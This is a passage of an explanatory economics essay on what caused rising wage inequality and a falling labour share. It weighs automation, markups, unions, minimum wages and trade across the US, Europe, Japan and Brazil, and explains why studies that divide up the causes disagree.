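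Their test has two weaknesses. It doesn't distinguish imports from high-wage countries, such as German aircraft parts, from imports from low-wage countries, such as Bangladeshi shirts, and an industry may import more because its American wages are high. A later study by Christian vom Lehn, which used China's exports to other rich countries to address the second weakness, also linked imports to a falling labour share. But Autor and colleagues found that labour's share fell no more in manufacturing industries that faced more Chinese competition. Offshoring remains a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is about as contested as the evidence for cheap machines.

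### Why the explanations add up to too much

| Cause | Fall in labour's share it would explain by itself |
|---|---|
| Cheaper capital goods, worldwide | 2.5 points |
| Productivity growth by industry, 19 countries, 1970–2007 | 7 points |
| Dearer imported materials, American industries | 6.2 points |
| Rising concentration, United States | Most of the fall |
| Higher markups, United States, 1980–2016 | 15 points |
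| Actual fall, United States | 6–8 points |

The markup figure comes from the calculation above, and the others come from studies that Grossman and Oberfield review. They found more than 12,000 works on the subject from a single decade, and they think the studies together explain many times the actual fall in labour's share for three reasons.

Several of the causes are stages of the same process. For example, a retailer might build an expensive logistics system that smaller rivals can't afford. It wins customers, its industry becomes more concentrated, it raises its markup, and it employs fewer people per sale. One economist attributes the lower labour share to software, another to concentration and a third to markups, and each reports the full effect. Grossman and Oberfield write that the answer to whether the cause was technology or market power "might well be 'yes.'" New technology may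 also have weakened unions, since skilled workers who can earn more on their own have less reason to bargain alongside unskilled ones.

Economists also prefer to publish causes that lowered labour's share. Forces that raised it get less attention, and adding up only the downward forces always overstates the net fall.

The third reason also complicates the studies of robots and imports. Comparisons between industries or firms miss changes that the whole economy shares, in this case changes in wages. A bakery might spend $60 on labour and $40 on ovens for each batch of bread. If a new method cuts the hours by a tenth, labour costs $54 and its share falls from 60 percent to 57. A researcher who compares this bakery with others will find that the method lowers labour's share. But if every business makes the same gain and competition for workers raises wages by 11 percent, labour costs $60 again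 and the national share returns to 60 percent.

David Autor and Anna Salomons found that labour's share of income fell in the industries where productivity grew fastest, and they attributed a fall of about 7 percentage points to automation. Grossman and Oberfield argue that this link is almost exactly as strong as one would expect if technology had only made workers more productive, in which case it would have had no effect on labour's share nationally. Their argument assumes, however, that wages eventually catch up with productivity. If employers have enough power to hold pay down, Autor and Salomons's estimate may be closer to the truth.

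The productivity slowdown could itself have lowered labour's share of income by changing how much education people acquire, a possibility that Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2017) model in *The productivity slowdown and the declining labor share*.

### Pay gaps between firms

If a few firms pulled ahead of the rest, their employees' pay might have risen faster too. In *Firming Up Inequality*, Song, Price and colleagues (2019) used records linking American workers to their employers from 1978 to 2013. They found that two thirds of the rise in earnings inequality came from widening gaps between firms' average pay, and one third from widening gaps within firms.

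This is weaker support for the superstar idea than it may seem, because Song and colleagues found that the mix of workers at each firm had changed, while firms had not grown further apart in what they paid similar workers. About half of the rise in pay inequality between firms came from highly paid people moving to firms that pay everyone well, and half from highly paid people increasingly working alongside one another.

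The second change can occur without anyone getting a raise. For example, two banks might each employ equal numbers of analysts at $60 an hour and cleaners at $20, so average pay is $40 at both. When the banks hand the cleaning to a contractor, their average rises to $60 and the contractor's is $20. All the inequality is now between firms, though nobody's pay has changed. If the contractor later cuts wages, overall inequality rises.

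In *Consolidated Advantage*, Wilmers and Aeppli (2021) attribute up to two thirds of the rise in wage inequality since 1999 to the growing concentration of high-paying occupations in high-paying workplaces. Managers and professionals have replaced production workers as the largest group at these workplaces. Automation of well-paid factory jobs would produce this pattern, but so would contracting out or the decline of unions.

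Very high salaries at the top of a firm raise its average pay, so inequality inside the firm can look like a gap between firms, as the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Is rising U.S. income inequality due to inequality inside individual firms?* points out. In a 2016 draft by Song and colleagues, gaps between firms explain 84 percent of the rise in pay inequality among firms with fewer than 10,000 employees, but in larger firms almost half of the rise took place inside the firm.

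### Executives and financiers

The models based on demand for graduates and on routine tasks explain little about pay at the very top, where machines took over hardly any work. In the race model, rising demand raises all graduates' pay equally, so the model can't explain why one graduate's pay rose tenfold while another's hardly changed.

The top 1 percent of households received about 10 percent of American income in 1980 and about 20 percent in the 2010s, according to Baker (2015) of the Center for Economic and Policy Research. Jon Bakija, Adam Cole and Bradley Heim used tax returns to identify these people. The Economic Policy Institute's *It's executives and the finance sector causing surging 1% income growth!* reports that the doubling of their share traces directly to pay among executives and in finance.

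Technology could have raised top pay by making companies larger. If one candidate for chief executive would add 0.5 percent more to a company's value than the next best, hiring her is worth an extra $5 million to a company valued at $1 billion and an extra $500 million to one valued at $100 billion. Good software can also let a fund manager invest ten times as much money without ten times the staff. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier argued in 2008 that the sixfold rise in chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003 matched a sixfold rise in the market value of large companies.

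Bivens and Mishel (2013), in *The Pay of Corporate Executives and Financial Professionals*, argue that most of the increase in top pay was rent, meaning income that others could have had without any loss of output. Chief executives can influence the directors who set their pay, and they usually receive shares, which gain value when the whole market rises. A bank that expects the government to rescue it can take larger risks and pay larger bonuses. Bivens and Mishel consider rising top incomes the main reason that living standards for low- and middle-income households lagged behind productivity.

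Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, objects that executives of private companies, corporate lawyers and hedge fund investors had similar gains, although no compliant board sets their pay. Bivens and Mishel replied by using Kaplan's own figures to show that chief executives' pay grew far faster than that of other highly paid workers (both arguments are in Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2014). Growth in company size doesn't automatically raise top pay either. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found that large companies grew considerably between the 1940s and the 1970s while their executives' pay hardly rose. Weaker unions, lower top tax rates or changed ideas about acceptable pay may therefore have been needed as well.

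Many people in the top 1 percent own medical practices, law firms and other private businesses. Matthew Smith and colleagues found that these businesses' profits drop sharply when the owner retires or dies young, and concluded that as much as three quarters of the profits are really pay for the owner's work. This is good evidence that the owners contribute something, but it doesn't show that a competitive market sets their income. Baker argues that licensing and other restrictions on competition raise doctors' pay, and that patents and copyright, which are also government policies, create much of the income that people attribute to technology.

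## Why did the same technology go with different wage trends in other countries and decades?

In the United States, computers spread while unions shrank and the real minimum wage fell, so it is hard to tell from American data alone which of these held pay down. Other rich countries bought much the same machines but had different schools, unions and wage laws. If technology was the main cause, pay should have followed a similar path in all these countries.

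### Six countries

Lawrence Katz, Gary Loveman and David Blanchflower (1995) found that pay gaps by education and occupation narrowed in the United States, Britain, Japan and France during the 1970s. In the 1980s the gaps widened sharply in the United States and Britain and moderately in Japan, but hardly at all in France up to the middle of the decade. Hoffmann, Lee and Lemieux (2020), in *Growing Income Inequality in the United States and Other Advanced Economies*, found that income inequality grew fast in Germany, Italy and Britain, but not in France.

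| Country | Pay gaps | Workers' real pay |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Widened sharply from about 1980 | Typical pay fell in the 1980s and grew from the late 1990s |
| Britain | Widened sharply in the 1980s | Typical pay grew until 2008, then stalled for about fifteen years |
| Canada | Widened less than in the United States | Median full-time pay was almost the same in 2005 as in 1980 |
| Germany | Widened at the top in the 1980s and at the bottom from the 1990s | Low pay fell from the mid-1990s until about 2010 |
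| France | Changed little | Typical pay grew slowly |
| Japan | Widened moderately in the 1980s | Average pay has hardly risen since the 1990s |

Rising pay inequality and stagnant pay did not always occur at the same time. In Britain, pay inequality rose in the 1980s while ordinary workers' real pay kept growing. British pay stalled only after 2008, when productivity also almost stopped growing. In Canada, median pay stagnated for a quarter of a century, but inequality rose much less.

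Recent wage trends also differ between countries. According to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, real wages in early 2026 were 1.4 percent lower than five years earlier in the United States but 3.6 percent higher in Britain. This difference is weak evidence about the effects of machines, because prices surged almost everywhere in those years and wages caught up at different speeds.

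### Did rigid wages turn the same shock into unemployment?

Supporters of the technology explanation answer the French case with an argument that Krugman popularized in 1994. Suppose new software makes the work of a group of clerks worth 10 percent less. If their wages can fall, most of them keep their jobs at lower pay. If a minimum wage or a union contract holds their wages up, employers lay some of them off. On this view, computers did the same damage in both countries, lowering pay in America and raising unemployment in France. French unemployment did rise from about 5 to about 9 percent between 1979 and 1987, while American unemployment was no higher in 1989 than in 1979.

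In 1999, David Card, Francis Kramarz and Thomas Lemieux tested whether rigid wages had reduced employment. They sorted workers in the United States, Canada and France by age and education and followed each group through the 1980s. The relative pay of less skilled groups fell a good deal in the United States, less in Canada and hardly at all in France. If rigid wages had reduced employment, the French groups whose American counterparts took pay cuts should have lost the most jobs. Card and his co-authors found little sign of this, because the pattern of employment changes across groups was much the same in all three countries.

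That result counts against the reply, though it comes from one decade and fairly broad groups of workers. Patrick Puhani found more support for the reply in 2008, when he compared Germany with the United States and separated German workers who had completed an apprenticeship from those who had not. But even if Krugman was right, wage-setting rules determined whether a fall in demand affected pay, so American pay would have stagnated because of both machines and American rules.

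### Graduates, robots and imports

Countries also differed in how many graduates they produced. In 1998 Kevin Murphy, Craig Riddell and Paul Romer found that graduates' relative pay had risen sharply in the United States during the 1980s and early 1990s but had fallen slightly in Canada. They applied the race model, with Katz and Murphy's estimates, to both countries. The model fitted if demand for graduates had grown at the same rate in both and Canada had simply expanded its universities faster.

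This is probably the best international evidence for the model of a race between education and technology. The estimates came from American data for earlier years, so they could easily have failed in Canada. But the model again predicts real pay badly. Faster growth in the supply of graduates should have raised the pay of Canadians without degrees, and the flat Canadian median shows no sign of that.

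Hoffmann and colleagues find that education accounts for much of the growth in American income inequality, partly because pay gaps between education groups widened and partly because the mix of workers changed. Pay varies more among graduates than among people who left school early, so a larger share of graduates means more inequality even if pay within each group stays the same. Education and capital income both mattered less in the large European economies, so other factors must have contributed more there. Christian Dustmann, Johannes Ludsteck and Uta Schönberg attributed part of the growth in wage inequality at the bottom in Germany to the decline of union agreements.

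The amount of automation does not by itself explain how pay changed. Germany and Japan installed far more industrial robots per worker than the United States did, but Japanese pay stagnated without an American-sized rise in inequality, and robots did not lower average pay in the German areas that received most of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo offer a reason in *Demographics and Automation* (2022). Firms in ageing countries bought robots because middle-aged factory workers were becoming scarce, and a machine that fills a vacancy does less harm to wages than one that replaces a worker.

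Countries also differed in how much use they made of computers. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that American-owned companies in Europe got more output from their computers than other companies there, so France may have been less exposed to the same technology. Exposure to imports varied as well. Between 2000 and 2018, trade eliminated about one in seven manufacturing jobs in the United States, one in ten in Western Europe and one in twenty-three in Canada, according to *Employment Outlook 2026: low unemployment masks deepening challenges for workers*, a summary of OECD research by the trade-union body TUAC. A comparison of six countries that differ in at least five ways can rule out the idea that technology alone determined the path of wages, but it can't measure how much technology contributed.

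### Automation during the postwar boom

Automation and rising pay also went together in the United States between 1948 and 1973, when farms replaced labourers with machines and factories installed automatic machine tools. Americans worried about automation at the time. A national commission on automation, which President Lyndon Johnson appointed in 1964, concluded two years later that weak demand for goods, not machines, had caused the unemployment of the late 1950s.

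Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that technology in those years also created work that only people could do. A factory that buys automatic machine tools needs programmers, maintenance technicians and quality inspectors. In their model, new tasks for people raise labour's share of income, and automating old ones lowers it.

They estimated both effects from each industry's labour share. They counted any fall beyond what changes in wages and machine prices could explain as tasks lost to automation, and any rise beyond that as new tasks. The table gives the effect on total demand for labour.

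| Percent a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to automation | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Gained from new tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Net effect | −0.01 | −0.35 |

Automation was already displacing workers during the postwar boom, at about two thirds of its later pace, but new tasks made up for it. After 1987 automation sped up and new tasks appeared more slowly. This could explain why automation coincided with shared wage growth in the first period but not in the second.

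Like their calculation for pay, the estimate can count the effects of weakening unions as automation. It can also count the effects of strong unions as new work. Both errors matter a great deal when comparing the 1950s with the 1990s. The effect is also modest. The net loss worsened by about 0.34 points a year, while typical pay grew 2.2 points a year more slowly after 1973 than in the boom.

### Counting new jobs by their names

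David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller looked for new work more directly in *New Frontiers* (2024), using the Census Bureau's index of job titles. The bureau updates the index as people report new titles. It added "airplane engineer" around 1950, "mental health aide" around 1970 and "conference planner" around 1990. The economists estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

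They also compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. Inventions that improved what an occupation produced led to new job titles and more demand for its workers, while inventions that took over its tasks did the opposite. The damage from task-replacing inventions grew after 1980, but the gains from the other kind did not. This supports the 2019 argument with quite different data.

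The 60 percent figure is probably too high. It comes from assuming that if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, 5 percent of its workers hold the new jobs. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, instead uses people's own descriptions of their jobs on census and survey forms. For titles introduced since 1970, the old method gives a share of about a third of workers in new jobs, while the share based on the forms is 18.3 percent in 2011–23.

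In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers held job titles introduced since 1930, or about 3.6 percent per decade of new titles. The recent data show 3.7 percent per decade. The comparison is rough, since some new jobs grow slowly and others disappear, but it shows no sign of a decline in new work.

In 1950 more than four in ten holders of new jobs worked in factories or offices, in the middle of the pay scale, while in 2011–23 more than four in ten were professionals or managers. Among people with less than four years of college, new factory and clerical jobs gave way to new jobs in health care and personal services. A young man without a degree could once move from an old factory job to a new one, but to get a new job now he must either earn a degree or accept lower pay.

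People in new job titles earned about 1.8 percent more than similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county in 2011–23, and 1.4 percent more in 1950. The premium was largest for the newest titles and had vanished for those from the 1970s, probably because more people had learned the skills. These premiums are far too small to explain the postwar wage boom by themselves, since in 1950 they would have raised average pay by about 0.1 percent. If new work supported wages then, it did so by keeping up demand for workers in general.

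New work came from government demand as well as technology, and that demand helped decide where new technical jobs appeared. Autor and colleagues compared counties where the government had paid for large factories during the Second World War with similar counties that got none. Both groups had equal shares of new work in 1940, but by 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with the factories. Nearly all of the difference was in jobs connected to new technology.

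### Was it the same technology?

Technology may also have arrived at a different pace. In *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo start from the idea that graduates learn new technologies more easily, so demand for graduates is high while a technology is new and falls as it becomes standard. They traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and job advertisements. According to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), 57 percent of the jobs linked to a new technology require a degree, but only 34 percent do eighty years later.

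By their count, inventors produced 25 to 30 such technologies a year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. In their model, this wave raises the college premium by 32 percent between 1980 and 2010, and the premium starts to fall back in the 2010s. The theory's strength is that it explains both the rise and the flattening with one cause. But American patent law became friendlier to inventors in the 1980s, so some of the surge may reflect more patenting rather than more invention. Productivity figures for those decades also show little sign of an eightfold surge in new technology. France, where the same inventions were available, had no comparable rise in inequality.

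### Pay gaps began to narrow

Around 2015, American pay gaps began to shrink for the first time in decades. The table is calculated from the pay series in EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*.

| Change in real hourly pay | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–2014 | −1% | +11% | +37% |
| 2014–2019 | +13% | +10% | +12% |
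| 2019–2024 | +15% | +6% | +7% |
| 2025 | −0.3% | +0.8% | +0.4% |

Low-paid workers' wages rose about 30 percent in eleven years, after thirty-five years without a gain. The median rose by 17 percent, slightly less than the 90th percentile, so the wage gap narrowed only in the lower half of the distribution. In *The Decline of Low-wage Jobs*, the share of hourly workers paid less than $15 in real terms falls from 38 percent in 2014 to 13 percent in 2024.

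Roh and Wilmers (2026), in *Declining Inequality and Persistent Inequality Structures*, calculate that the decade's decline in earnings inequality reversed about 40 percent of the rise since 1982. They used a government survey of workplaces that lists each employer's occupations and wages, which let them separate pay differences between occupations from those between employers. Most of the decline came from smaller pay gaps between occupations. Between 2014 and 2021, real pay rose by 16 percent in food service and 11 percent in factory production, and fell by 4 percent for managers. If low-paid occupations had not gained on the rest, inequality would hardly have changed. Pay differences between people doing the same job at the same workplace stayed as large as before.

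Middle-paid jobs did not recover. Clerical work's share of employment fell by 3.6 percentage points in those seven years. In 2015, workers in low-paid occupations were half as likely as those in middle-paid occupations to work for a high-paying employer. By 2021 they were three quarters as likely, and their gain came from middle-paid workers' losses. The extra pay in union, manufacturing and government jobs, which had once supported many middle-paid workers, also shrank.

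### Employers short of staff

Both studies of why pay gaps narrowed in this period point to the shortage of workers. Roh and Wilmers found that pay gaps narrowed more in places where unemployment fell more, and that nearly nine tenths of this effect came through gaps between occupations. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, estimate that wage gains among low-paid workers after the pandemic reversed about a third of the rise in the 90/10 gap since 1980. These gains were largest in the states where employers had the most trouble hiring, and they went mainly to young people without degrees who changed employers.

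Autor, Dube and McGrew also found that these workers had become more likely to leave low-paying firms. In the textbook formula for employer power, a worker who produces $24 an hour earns $16 if a 1 percent pay cut eventually shrinks the firm's staff by 2 percent, and $18 if it shrinks the staff by 3 percent. A shortage of workers can therefore raise pay by making workers more likely to quit over low wages, even if nobody's output changes.

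Dube reports in *The Wage Compression that Persisted* that most of the narrowing had lasted to November 2025 and looks stronger after adjusting for workers' age, education and sex. So the narrowing did not come from low-paid workers dropping out of the figures, as some of the 2020 jump did.

The explanations for the earlier widening lead to different expectations for these years:

| Explanation | What it implies after 2014 | What happened |
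|---|---|---|
| Race between education and technology | The college premium moves gradually with supply and demand | It fell abruptly after the pandemic |
| Automation of routine work | Clerical and factory jobs keep shrinking | They did, but pay in those jobs rose |
| Weaker unions | The middle keeps losing ground to the top | It did, slightly |
| Minimum wages and unemployment | The lowest-paid gain when states raise the minimum and jobs are plentiful | They gained most |

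Only the last row implies that low pay should rise much faster than median pay. Firms kept buying software after 2014, and the studies that attribute the gains to staff shortages and higher state minimum wages can explain why the gains varied from place to place. Katz still finds the race model useful but says the years since the pandemic depart from it, possibly because of remote work, AI, inflation and tight labour markets. The narrowing began seven years before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have started it.

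The recovery shows that low pay was not a fixed result of what low-paid workers could produce in a computerized economy. It does not show that technology was harmless before 2014. As Roh and Wilmers point out, wages can recover without a reversal of whatever first held them down. A shortage of workers could also have hidden continuing damage from automation, and their evidence on clerical jobs suggests that the damage did continue.

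Aboobaker and Skott (2025), in *The recent compression of US wage inequality*, are more cautious about the role of the labor shortage. They attribute most of the sharp narrowing in wage inequality to the special circumstances of the pandemic, including government measures that strengthened workers' bargaining position, and doubt that low unemployment would keep reducing inequality over the long run.

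The labour market has since weakened. In 2025 average unemployment rose from 4.0 to 4.3 percent and monthly job growth fell from 168,000 to 49,000. Real pay at the 10th percentile fell by 0.3 percent, to $14.56 an hour. EPI blames the Trump administration's tariffs, deportations and layoffs of federal workers, but its wage figures can't separate the effects of those policies from other causes of the slowdown. By the second quarter of 2026, real private-sector wages were 0.4 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, as higher energy prices pushed up inflation.

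## Why do studies that divide up the causes disagree?

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 percent of a rise in American pay inequality to automation. Mishel and Bivens, who studied the same country over almost the same years, attribute 55 percent of a pay gap to high unemployment, weaker unions and globalization, and nothing to automation since 1995. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two pairs were explaining different gaps.

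Other studies divide up the causes of different outcomes in different places. *The causes of rising wage inequality* (Kristal and Cohen, 2017) compares 43 American industries. *New technologies and the rise of wage inequality* (Sebastian, Salas-Rojo and colleagues, 2026) covers Spain, and *Supply, Demand, Institutions, and Firms* (Haanwinckel, 2023) covers Brazil, where inequality fell.

| Study | What it explains | Years | Imagined alternative | Result |
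|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Rise in pay gaps between 500 groups of American workers | 1980–2016 | No automation after 1980 | Automation: 52% |
| Mishel and Bivens | Gap between American productivity and median pay | 1979–2017 | Lower unemployment, with unions and trade as in 1979 | These three: 55% |
| Katz | Rise in American wage inequality | 1980–2023 | No change in the return to education | Education: 54% |
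| Kristal and Cohen | Rise in wage inequality in 43 American industries | 1968–2012 | No change in unions, the minimum wage or computers | Unions and minimum wage: about half; computers: about a quarter |
| Sebastian and colleagues | Pay gaps between 408 groups of Spanish workers | 2000–2019 | No effect of automation | Gini coefficient 21.5% lower |
| Haanwinckel | Fall in pay inequality among Brazilian employees | 1998–2012 | Minimum wage, education or demand as in 1998 | Minimum wage: 32–59% of the fall |

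The Spanish figure is a percentage of the level of inequality, while the others are percentages of a change. If a Gini coefficient rose from 30 to 36, and its final level would have been 21.5 percent lower without automation, it would have fallen to about 28 without automation. Automation would then explain more than the whole rise.

Two studies can give opposite answers and both be right if one looks at the pay gap between groups of workers and the other at the gap between pay and productivity. Suppose three equal groups of workers earn $16, $20 and $24 an hour, and productivity then rises by 20 percent. Machines take over tasks from the lowest-paid group and help the highest-paid one, while weaker unions let employers keep all the extra output. Pay ends up at $13, $20 and $27. Automation explains all of the widening between the groups, but it doesn't explain why the middle group earns $20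 instead of $24.

Results also depend on whether a study measures pay or household income. Doorley, Gromadzki and colleagues (2023) found in *Automation and Income Inequality in Europe* that robots lowered the relative hourly pay and employment of exposed groups in 14 countries between 2006 and 2018, much as in the United States. But robots had little effect on inequality in household incomes, which also depend on partners' earnings, taxes and benefits.

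### Counting a cause first or last

Two economists using the same data on the same pay gap can still disagree about how much each cause contributed, because one cause can strengthen another's effect. Suppose that automation alone would have widened the gap by 12 points and the decline of unions alone by 10, but that together they widened it by 30. The extra 8 points might arise because a union would have made the employer retrain displaced welders for other well-paid jobs in the plant, while without one the same machines push them into worse-paid work.

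| | Counted first | Counted last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 12 points, 40% | 20 points, 67% | 16 points, 53% |
| Union decline | 10 points, 33% | 18 points, 60% | 14 points, 47% |

Suppose the wage gap grew by 30 points, and that automation alone would have widened it by 12 points and the decline of unions alone by 10. An economist who calculates what automation would have done by itself attributes 40 percent of the growth to it. Another, who calculates how much less the gap would have grown without automation, subtracts the unions' 10 points from 30 and attributes 67 percent to it. If specialists in each cause use the first method, the two shares add up to 73 percent, and if they use the second, the shares add up to 127 percent.

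Averaging the two orders, a method called the Shapley value, makes the shares add up to 100. Its equal division of the extra 8 points is a convention for sharing credit, not a finding about machines or unions.

### Brazil's falling inequality

Haanwinckel's work on Brazil shows how much the order can matter. He built a model of 151 local labour markets in which employers have some power over pay, and estimated it from records of formal jobs, which employers report to the government. He then simulated three changes between 1998 and 2012, separately and together: Brazilians became better educated, the minimum wage nearly doubled after inflation, and employers' demand for different kinds of worker shifted.

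He measured inequality by the variance of log wages, which rises when pay spreads out in percentage terms. The variance fell by 0.22, from 0.73. The last column below is the sum of his estimates of how the changes affected one another.

| Cause | Effect acting alone | Effect when added last |
|---|---|---|
| More education | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| Shifts in demand | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Higher minimum wage | −0.13 | −0.07 |

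The minimum wage explains about 59 percent of the fall if it comes first and 32 percent if it comes last. On its own, it would have made well-paid kinds of worker less likely to cluster in high-paying firms, but that effect disappeared when the other changes happened at the same time.

In the race model, more graduates should narrow pay gaps. In Haanwinckel's model, they narrowed gaps inside firms, which reduced the pay gap between education levels by 39 log points. But the larger supply of graduates also helped high-paying firms with many skilled workers expand, which widened the gap by 40 log points and left almost no net effect. A model with only one kind of firm can't capture the second effect, however good the data.

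Studies also disagree because they make different assumptions about where people can work. In *Earnings Inequality and the Minimum Wage*, Engbom and Moser attribute 45 percent of the fall in Brazil's earnings inequality between 1996 and 2018 to the minimum wage, with effects reaching far up the pay scale. Haanwinckel finds almost no effect on workers above the bottom fifth by productivity. Engbom and Moser's model lets workers move to better firms anywhere in the country. Haanwinckel's lets them move only within their region, and low-skilled workers who join better firms make the middle-skilled staff there less valuable. Few Brazilians commute between regions, which supports Haanwinckel's assumption, but some people move to another region over 14 years.

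Demand appears to be the most important cause in Brazil, but it is a residual, like the demand for graduates in Katz and Murphy's calculation. It covers the commodity export boom, Chinese competition, the internet, robots and stricter enforcement of labour law. Firpo and Portella (2025), in *Declining Wage Inequality in Developing Countries*, review the Brazilian research and put trade liberalization and the commodity boom together at only 5 to 10 percent. If that is right, most of what the model attributes to demand has no identified cause. Some new technologies may have widened pay gaps while other changes narrowed them by more.

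A residual also includes a model's errors. Haanwinckel's model matches most features of Brazilian pay well, but it shows the gap between university and secondary-school graduates falling slightly between 1998 and 2012, when the actual gap rose slightly. That gap is the Brazilian counterpart of the college premium, so the model is least reliable for the comparison that matters most in the American debate.

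### When one cause produces another

Dividing up the causes is harder still if one of them caused another. *Deunionization, Technical Change and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Violante, 2001) argues that new technology itself breaks up unions. Unions narrow pay differences, and skilled members accept lower pay as long as membership gives them something in return, such as training or insurance against bad years. Once technology raises what they could earn elsewhere, they leave, or young people with the same skills never join.

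A plant might employ equal numbers of skilled workers, who produce $30 an hour, and unskilled workers, who produce $18. Its union halves the pay gap between them, and skilled workers value the union's other benefits at $4 an hour. New software then raises skilled workers' output to $36 an hour.

| | Skilled pay | Unskilled pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union, old technology | $27.00 | $21.00 | $6 |
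| Union, new technology | $31.50 | $22.50 | $9 |
| No union, new technology | $36.00 | $18.00 | $18 |

Before the software, skilled workers get the equivalent of $31 an hour in the union and $30 outside it. Afterwards they get $35.50 in the union and $36 outside, so they leave and the union collapses. Unskilled workers' pay falls to $3 below its original level, though the software does not change what they produce.

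Suppose new software leads to a union's collapse, and the wage gap widens from $6 to $18. Without the software, the union would have survived and the gap would still be $6, so technology explains all of the $12 increase. If a law had kept the union alive, the gap would have reached only $9, so the union's collapse explains three quarters of the increase. Both statements are true, but a researcher who holds union membership constant would credit the software with just $3.

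Kristal and Cohen set out to estimate the independent effect of each cause. They measured computers directly, which is better than attributing to technology whatever the other causes don't explain. But if computers helped to weaken unions, some of the half they attribute to unions and the minimum wage is also due to computers.

The evidence that technology weakened unions is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues note that American pay inequality began to rise in the early 1970s, while the overall share of workers in unions fell only from the 1980s. In Britain, too, inequality began to rise in 1977, before union membership fell after 1979. But they acknowledge that American unions had been losing ground in the private sector since the 1950s. Until the late 1980s, membership fell fastest among young men, just as more of them were going to college. That fits the theory, but it would also fit if employers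 kept unions out of new workplaces, where many young people start. A growing share of non-union workers said they wanted a union, which is hard to explain if workers were leaving by choice, although the theory concerns only skilled workers. Acemoglu and colleagues also name changes in the law and opposition from managers as causes.

Wage rules also affect technology, because they change which machines are worth buying. Patent records suggest that when low-skilled wages rise by 10 percent, firms produce roughly 10 to 22 percent more automation inventions. If so, the falling real minimum wage of the 1980s gave American employers less reason to automate low-paid work, and a higher minimum might have both protected pay and increased automation.

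Rents tie the two causes together in a similar way. The factory in the earlier example replaced a $27-an-hour worker with a $24 machine. It would not have done so if the machine had not existed, or if a union contract had not raised the wage above $24. Both causes were necessary, so all of the automation can be attributed to either one.

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute all the rents that workers lost in this way to automation, and these make up 10 of their 52 percentage points. They compare this result with a 1992 study by John Bound and George Johnson, which found that lost rents explained 10 to 20 percent of the changes in pay between groups from 1979 to 1988. The 1992 estimate covers rents lost for any reason, including weaker unions and imports. If it also held after 1988, automation would account for at least half of all lost rents, leaving less of the loss to be explained by other causes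 than their advocates believe.

### Automation and AI in Spain

Sebastian and colleagues estimated the effects of several causes together, but without a full model of the economy. They divided Spanish employees into 408 groups by sex, age, education and region, and scored each group by how routine its jobs were in 2000. They then estimated how much less pay had grown by 2019 in the groups with the most routine work, holding constant initial pay and factors such as trade, offshoring, education and markups. To limit the effect of local conditions, they also predicted each group's score from the industries where its members had worked a decade earlier. They added the estimated loss back to each group's pay and recalculated inequality.

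Without automation, the pay gap between highly and less educated workers would have been 43 percent smaller in 2019. Sebastian and colleagues conclude that automation mainly lowered pay in the middle, but their own calculation suggests that the bottom lost more. Without automation, the lowest-paid tenth's share of all pay would have been 2.2 percent higher, and the middle half's share only 0.15 percent higher. Trade and markups had smaller effects that varied by period. Groups in regions that traded more had faster pay growth.

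For 2015 to 2019, Sebastian and colleagues added artificial intelligence, using an index of how far advances in tasks such as image recognition and translation overlapped with the abilities each job requires. Pay grew faster in more exposed groups, which were mostly well-paid graduates. AI therefore raised inequality by raising pay at the top, and without it the Gini coefficient would have been 9.9 percent lower. This finding is fragile. A second index, based on the wording of patents, pointed the other way, though not reliably. When they tried to separate AI from automation using only the exposure predicted from past industries, the estimates for the first index became too imprecise to use. The data also end before chatbots spread.

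The automation result is more reliable, but probably too large. The estimates imply that if two groups started on the same pay, the one with the most routine work would end up about 64 percent behind the one with the least. They also imply that low-paid groups caught up quickly, by about 7 percent for every 10 percent they had started behind. Some of that catching up may be sampling error, since a group whose average pay the survey understated in 2000 would seem to gain later. Such errors would also exaggerate the harm from automation, because most groups with routine jobs started out low-paid.

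Estimates also depend on which index of routine work is used. Over ten-year periods, the estimated effect on the Gini coefficient is 19 percent with the newer index and 12 percent with the older one, which counts manual jobs as hard to automate. From 2000 to 2019, automation accounts for 3 percent of the pay gap between men and women with the newer index and 29 percent with the older one. This Gini coefficient compares group averages, so, like Acemoglu and Restrepo's figure, it leaves out inequality among similar workers.

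Sebastian and colleagues include no measure of unions or the minimum wage, so their calculation can't settle the American argument between automation and policy. They did find that an omitted cause would have to explain about a third of the remaining variation in both exposure to automation and pay growth to remove the effect of automation entirely. That is a demanding standard, but a weaker omitted cause could still account for part of the 21.5 percent.
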